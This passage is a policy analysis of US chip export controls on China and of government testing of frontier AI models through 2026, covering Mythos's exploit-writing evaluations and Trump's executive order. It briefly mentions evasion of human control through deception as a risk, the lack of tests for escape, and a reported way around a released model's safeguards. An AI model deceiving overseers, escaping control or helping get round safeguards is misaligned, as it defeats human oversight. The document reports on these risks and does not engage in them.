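Nvidia's sales to China almost certainly did not displace Huawei's in 2026. Khawam put the January rule's cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. This implies domestic output of about 450,000, while Chinese companies had said they wanted millions. With a shortage that large, Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. If China bought up to the cap, its supply of new chips would rise from 450,000 to about 1.35 million, and Huawei's sales would hardly change.

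The theory would become more plausible if Chinese chip output approached Chinese demand. Unsold Huawei chips would be good evidence for it, as would a fall in Huawei's prices after Nvidia shipments resumed, or Chinese labs still choosing American chips when they could get comparable domestic ones.

Beijing's behavior is harder to interpret. It told companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, then told technology companies to pause H200 orders, and later gave conditional approvals that reportedly required them to buy domestic chips as well. Sacks can reply that Beijing would not protect Huawei unless American chips threatened it. But if Beijing can require companies to buy domestic chips, it can also allow American ones only where domestic chips fall short, which would defeat the plan to starve Huawei. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that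 the purpose of importing chips is "to catch up better".

Chinese researchers describe a shortage of computing power. Alibaba's leading AI scientist said in January that, mainly because of this shortage, there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. People in his position have some reason to complain, since complaints may bring them more chips, but a shortage is consistent with the production figures.

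The record since 2022 also complicates the hawks' case. Four years of controls did not stop Chinese labs from building strong models such as Kimi K3, and Chinese chipmakers have gained market share at home. It is unclear how much of the chipmakers' growth the controls caused, because Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022. The strength of Chinese models is also ambiguous evidence about the controls, since Chinese labs have copied from American models and used American chips they were not supposed to have.

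By late November the Commerce Department had approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and MI325Xs, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records cited by the Associated Press. The Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. So nobody has yet seen what large H200 sales would do to Huawei.

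### Smuggling, rented chips and location checks

An export ban also works only if it keeps chips out of China. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company before shipping chips to China. In 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. Procurement records show that blacklisted Chinese universities also obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

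The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company and Nvidia customer. The Commerce and Justice departments are investigating whether it sent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Singapore questioned Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but did not find enough evidence to charge her.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Smuggling on this scale supports the hawks' view that Chinese buyers cannot replace these chips with domestic ones, since they would otherwise have no reason to pay smugglers, but it also shows that some chips get past the controls.

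Some of the ways Chinese companies get around the chip controls are legal. A Chinese developer can rent time on chips in Malaysia, which ordinary chip controls do not cover because no chip enters China. A Chinese owner can also buy chips through a company in the US. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two such Chinese-owned customers.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, through inspections, company statements or electronic signals. Cotton, who also wrote the DATA Act, wants fewer rules on building AI in the United States and more on exports.

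The electronic version relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that no other device has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after a round trip of two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away, which is consistent with a data center in southern Malaysia. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key. The check does not show who is renting the chip.

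In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and a physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but on November 30 it announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the US to run software that verifies the location and identity of its chips. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

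The inspections look weaker. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, pointed out that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirement, which is a long time for anyone who expects AGI by the end of the decade.

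### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH Acts

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, Congress's first serious attempt to limit the sales. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Microsoft and Amazon, which would have had priority as buyers, supported it. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill in December.

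Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then wrote a stronger bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from the law on arms sales and, in its January 2026 version, divides chips into two groups:

- For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.
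- For more powerful chips such as Blackwell, the department would have to refuse every license, with no waiver. The same would apply to less powerful chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if they met the lower group's processing thresholds.

The second provision is aimed at Nvidia's practice of designing chips specifically for the Chinese market, such as the A800 and the H20. Nvidia could still seek licenses for the H200, but it could not design a successor for China with the same performance.

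The first provision is weaker than it sounds because a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam explained that the real bargaining over arms sales happens before the formal notice, when a committee leader can ask for briefings or place a hold. A similar custom might develop for chip sales, but the bill could not guarantee it.

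The January version would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the lead over China. Its thresholds would then have stayed in place for at least two years. But it would have let trusted American cloud companies install chips in most other countries without some of the licenses they now need.

The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21. When someone on social media called it an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." That complaint is weak as a constitutional argument, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and presidents control exports only under laws Congress has passed. In 1998, for example, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved them to stricter State Department licensing because of worries about China.

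Shortly before the vote, around a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days. Two of the posts contained the same typo. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who paid. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

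### The August letter and the question of who is behind the controls

In July 2026 senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into their version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which come largely from the Netherlands and Japan. Beijing objected that the three measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

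On August 27 three right-leaning groups asked House leaders to keep all three bills in the final law. They were American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. The groups wrote that letting adversaries buy the chips and tools they need to challenge American dominance is "dangerous and shortsighted" (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The Foundation for American Innovation generally takes no institutional positions, so its signature counts for more than another staff essay would. The White House and the technology industry opposed the bills.

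Opponents of the controls, including Sacks, have also accused AI safety advocates of being behind the policy. In this account, people who fear AI want the state to control computing power everywhere and are using rivalry with China as a respectable reason to start. Sacks has pointed to Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials.

The charge has some basis. The foundation takes money from Anthropic and from Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is following the chip bills closely. A system that can locate every advanced chip would also be useful for enforcing an international limit on AI development, whether or not it was designed for that.

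Hawks answer that their position is older than the alliance. Trump's first administration sought to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them before most safety groups had any influence in Washington. Heritage Action and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which endorsed the OVERWATCH Act, can hardly be fronts for people who want to stop AI. Hawks also point to the other side's spending. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act.

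The contents of the bills are better evidence of what their supporters want than the donors are. The OVERWATCH Act would make it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to install American chips in allied countries, which someone who wanted less AI everywhere would have little reason to support. Hawks want the US to go faster than China, while many safety advocates want everyone to go more slowly. The two groups can agree on limiting chip sales to China even if they disagree about chips in the US. Commercial interests are just as mixed, since Nvidia profits from Chinese sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips.

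### The defense bill in December 2026

Nvidia and AMD spent the autumn asking the White House to remove or soften the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in the conservative outlet Townhall that Congress should pass the defense bill without the measures to avoid harming the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

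Huang's resignation and return weakened that side. On November 30 Nvidia said it would support Congress's efforts to limit chip transfers (Stepansky, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Three days later Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At the hearing, he told Huang that there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

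Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, as Faisal reported on December 4, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. They had changed some of the terms:

- The OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers.
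- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version would have forbidden it.

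The MATCH Act addresses lax enforcement by allies, a problem CoCom also had, and it may matter most in the long run. China is short of AI chips because it lacks the capacity to manufacture them. Better chipmaking machines would ease that shortage permanently, whereas imported H200s eventually wear out.

By December 5 Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill or voted on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants its money for the military and the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier. If it drops these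 measures too, their sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licenses, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

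## Government testing of frontier models, 2023 to June 2026

A conservative who distrusts regulators has more reason to object to government testing than to chip controls, because testing concerns models that American companies are about to release, while chip controls limit what a rival can build. Government testing also began under President Biden, in an order that Trump repealed on his first day back in office.

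### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

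Companies had to report their training plans for such models, how they protected the model weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster with that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Officials would therefore have learned of nearly every site where a training run of that size could take less than two weeks.

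The order did not let officials block a model's release. Conservatives objected to its use of the Defense Production Act as a legal basis and to its breadth. The Mercatus Center noted that worries about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, as well as security, had motivated the order.

The Biden administration also set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier labs. Trump's repeal on January 20, 2025 ended the duty to report but not the agreements, because the labs had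 signed them voluntarily.

### From safety to security

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still test models, but for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in foreign models and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

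Lutnick's examples omit evasion of human control, the third danger on Biden's list. The closest example is covert, malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. People who expect superintelligence have reason to worry about covert behavior in American systems too, so the change in purpose dropped the test that matters most to them.

Much of CAISI's published work compared Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Digital Today reported that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier across five fields.

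CAISI kept testing American models, mostly out of public view. By May 5, 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that day that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the program, and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers could also see capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies could take part, and some testing could take place in classified settings.

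The center had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave the department's milder account that it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing his paperwork. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The center had Republican defenders, including Senator Ted Budd (2026), who wrote in *CAISI Letter* in June that its research made the American AI industry more competitive.

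### What Mythos could do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a month of internal tests. When a user asked, Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in or take control.

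The company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did it 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. It also found a way to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through a flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. The thousand runs of that search cost less than $20,000 altogether and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

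The researchers counted thousands more flaws that the model rated as severe. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89 percent of them. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and the researchers attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, other labs' models will become as skilled at hacking as they improve, whether or not the labs intend it.

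Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos sound formidable, so the outside tests matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, a class that no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten tries. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen public benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits.

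Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies whose software much of the economy depends on, so that they could fix flaws in that software first.

### How opinion moved

David Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still had influence there. In an interview in late April, he accepted that models like Mythos that had dangerous new abilities could not be released to the public as soon as they were ready, and he seemed to favor a staggered release. Ball, who reported this in Hyperdimensional, thought that officials had until then systematically played down catastrophic risks, and that denying those risks might finally have stopped being a viable strategy.

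Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded publicly that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, collects these reactions.

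### Ball's proposal

Ball published his own plan on May 4 in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. The title comes from a rule that pilots in an emergency should keep control of the aircraft before working out where to go or explaining the situation. Ball thought lawsuits were a poor defense against rare catastrophes, so he accepted that such catastrophes often call for deliberate regulation.

Ball was alarmed that the White House had already refused Anthropic's request to give Mythos to more companies. He could find no formal process or specific legal authority behind the refusal. He called the arrangement "basically a licensing regime" with no basis in law or technical reality, and thought federal policy was heading toward something worse than it had been under Biden.

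For the next few months, he proposed instead a limited government role, set out publicly. CAISI, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would write tests for a single skill, finding software flaws, and set a score above which a developer would have to stagger its model's release. A developer whose model improved in other ways but stayed below the threshold could release it at once.

The threshold would be at least the score of the world's best open-weight model, and would rise whenever a better one appeared. Holding back an American model that hacks no better than one anybody can download would protect nobody.

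Ball suggested testing each model in three versions: with no guardrails, with the refusals the developer had trained into it, and with those refusals plus the filters and monitoring around the finished service. The final score would be a weighted or unweighted average of the three.

On a hypothetical test scored from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 40, and officials set the threshold at 60. A new American model scores 90 without guardrails, 50 with its trained refusals and 25 with every safeguard on. The average is 55, so the company may release it. If officials instead give the unguarded version half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the score is about 64 and the company must wait. If a Chinese lab then publishes an open-weight model that scores 65, the threshold has to rise to at least 65, and the company may release its model.

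So the weight given to each score can decide the outcome, and Ball did not specify the weights. Another weakness of the averaging is that a spy who steals the model gets the version that scores 90, however good the company's filters are. The unguarded score should therefore count for more at a lab with poor security. The exemption for models that improve in other ways may also help few companies if hacking skill comes with general progress in coding, as it did at Anthropic.

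The open-weight floor would have kept most delays short. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open model trailed by about eight months, so a typical restriction would have lapsed in less than a year if the gap in hacking was similar. But such a floor also lets foreign developers decide how much danger Americans must accept. This became a practical concern in July, when CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking skills just before its planned open release (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

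### Why Ball did not want government to do all the testing

Ball doubted that CAISI could do this work. Congress had never formally authorized it, and its budget was below $10 million. CAISI is also part of NIST, which is not a regulator and does not usually act like one.

Ball also objected that the government has a conflict of interest, which more money would not resolve. It wants software flaws fixed, but its spies use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers. Washington has an official process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. Ball would happily let a company such as Microsoft use Mythos to find and repair a flaw that American spies were using, but he expected a regulator with sole power over releases to be tempted to hoard the best models for the state.

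He also asked readers to imagine the politicians they trusted least holding that power. For these reasons, he wanted licensed private verifiers to do much of the checking, as he had since 2025.

The argument about hidden flaws is sound, but it applies only to hacking. Spies gain nothing from a model that helps terrorists make a virus, so the government has less reason to keep such a model for itself. Much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is also classified. Ball's doubts about money, staff and political interference apply to every kind of test.

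### The signing that Trump called off

By mid-May officials had drafted an order under which labs could voluntarily show the government their strongest models. They had also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading it, and the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves, partly because CAISI's experts do not necessarily see classified information.

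On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an order the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Politico reported that he was also unhappy that some chief executives were sending deputies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reported that Sacks had telephoned the president without telling other officials. According to Kahn, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that build frontier models, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had favored the order.

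Sacks feared that a voluntary review would work as a license in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The leaked text, which appears in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already made participation voluntary and ruled out a license, so his objection was to what the process might become. It resembles Ball's warning that rules create path dependency.

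Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, answered that the government was already getting access to models through back channels, on terms it set case by case. They argued that stopping the order would leave that arrangement in place, and that a disaster would then produce a hasty and much harsher response. They conceded that under the draft's 90-day window, a lab that took part would release its model later than a lab that did not. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noted that developers once released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model qualified and used the full 90 days, officials would have about six under review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window.

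Trump signed the revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences from the May draft. The window had fallen from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14, and the framework's drafters must now also consult the secretary of commerce. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who was once Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but lost the war. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window, and both him and Hassett's deputy Ryan Baasch with the language against licensing. That language appears word for word in the May draft, so it did not result from the cancellation.

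### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian systems, and directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

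Section 3 covers testing, and gave officials until August 1 to do the following:

- Benchmarks, 3(a): the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work on a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
- Designation, 3(a): the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
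- Early access, 3(b): a developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
- Trusted partners, 3(b): the developer and the government together choose who else gets early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
- Disclaimer, 3(c): nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

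Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 makes the whole order subject to available funding, and the order itself provides no funding.

The White House text places the 30 days before release to trusted partners and sets no date for public release. If a developer hands over a model on July 1, hospitals and banks might get it on July 31, and everyone else weeks or months later, or never. The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorizes. It does not affect the government's powers under other laws, and officials used one of those powers against Anthropic later that month.

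On the day of the signing, the White House publicly wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight overreach, according to Fortune (2026).

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on biological data | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None; a developer may offer up to 30 days of access |
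| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA designates; Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |

Biden's order named automated discovery of software flaws as a danger two and a half years before Mythos. It required companies mainly to provide information, whereas Trump's order requests voluntary access to the model itself, from which officials can learn much more. Its trigger is also better than a compute threshold because it is based on what a model can do, but it covers only one danger. The order never mentions AGI and includes no test for whether a model could automate AI research or escape its developer's control. A government could have written it in response to Mythos without any particular view about superintelligence.

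### How well the tests could work

Hacking is a sensible place to start testing because, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes, a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. Experts disagree, by contrast, about how to tell whether a model would really help someone make a biological weapon.

A model's test score can depend on how much computing the testers use and which version they test. The British testers found that Mythos kept improving as they let it do more computing, up to the limit of their budget, so testers with a smaller budget would have rated it lower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later they tried a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten tries instead of three and beat a second simulated network that the first version could not.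 A government that clears one version may therefore learn little about the one that customers use a few months later. In his essay in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that officials should examine whole systems, because a model that looks unremarkable alone may be dangerous once someone connects it to other software.

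Thirty days is also short for the repairs that early access is supposed to allow. Ferren pointed out that finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to install the fix, especially in school districts and water plants. Anthropic's policy gives software makers up to 135 days before the company publishes the details of a flaw. The partners may get early access for longer than the government does, but the order does not guarantee it.

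The choice of the NSA revives Ball's worry about hidden flaws, because the agency both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones. It is probably the most expert tester available, and keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a lab to train its model to pass, but also makes the test hard for outsiders to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no public criteria govern who becomes a trusted partner. A bank left off the list would not know why, and would have weaker tools than its rivals against the same hackers. The federation proposed that independent research centers already under contract to the Pentagon check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for partners.

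### Whether a voluntary scheme can bind anyone

Just Security called the order's lack of a mandate its main flaw. A safety rule exists to restrain "the developer who would rather not be bound", but if participation is voluntary, a reckless lab can decline and a cooperative one can withdraw when a competitor is about to overtake it.

A mandate would add little to the coverage of the voluntary scheme. By May, five large American developers had testing agreements with CAISI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The obvious absentee was Meta, whose chief executive had lobbied against the May draft. An American mandate would not reach a Chinese lab that publishes its weights from Beijing. Nobody has run such a test before, so officials may set the threshold badly. That would do much less harm under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that thinks the test is wrong can ignore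 it.

Ferren expected the labs to take part, if only to forestall more invasive regulation. That is probably right, but it means the labs will cooperate only while they believe the government would otherwise compel them. The more firmly they believe this, the closer the scheme comes to the de facto licensing that Sacks feared.

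## How the government came to restrict model releases, February to November 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology, and people still disagree about how much that dispute explains what followed.

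### The Pentagon contract dispute

In 2024, the Biden administration agreed to use Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems, under a contract that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill targets without human involvement. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both limits. Ball gave this history in a March interview on the EconTalk podcast (Hoover Institution, 2026). He said that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official confirmed in the fall of 2025, reviewed the contract and decided that the military could not accept the restrictions.

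In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

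The government normally applies this label to companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei. It stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth had threatened to go much further and forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all do business with the military, so Anthropic could have lost its chips, its cloud computing and several of its largest investors under such a ban. In *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional on March 2, Ball called the threat "corporate murder", though he doubted that Hegseth had the power to carry it out.

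Ball conceded part of the Pentagon's case. He thought a manufacturer may tell the Air Force that a jet is not certified above a certain altitude but probably should not forbid the Air Force to fly there, and that Anthropic's terms were closer to a prohibition. But two administrations had signed those terms. If the Pentagon had changed its mind, it could have canceled the contract and written a procurement rule against such terms in classified work. Ball thought that punishing the company instead attacked private property, a principle conservatives have traditionally valued, because an owner who may not refuse the government's terms does not fully control what he owns.

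He also expected the designation to raise the cost of capital for the whole AI industry, because investors would have to consider what Washington might do to any company. If AI is an ordinary product with substitutes, customers who distrust the American government will buy it elsewhere. Ball, who forecast AGI, believed American models would improve so fast that nobody could do without them, in which case customers might put up with the risk. But he thought administration officials believed that progress had slowed since the summer of 2025, which made the designation especially reckless on their own view of AI.

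Most of Trump's supporters, however, applauded the designation, according to Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'*. Eastman (2026) defended it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

Federal courts split over the designation. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action two to one under a different law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that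 the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing national security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic said it was considering further appeals.

### The order of June 12

The White House had begun to influence releases in the spring, when it asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials apparently worried both that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers in addition to the government. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with an already hostile administration.

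In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the new Mythos 5 with strict safeguards against misuse. Within days, officials learned of a reported way around some of those safeguards. According to David Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it put the product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that other companies' public models shared it. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not determine which account was right.

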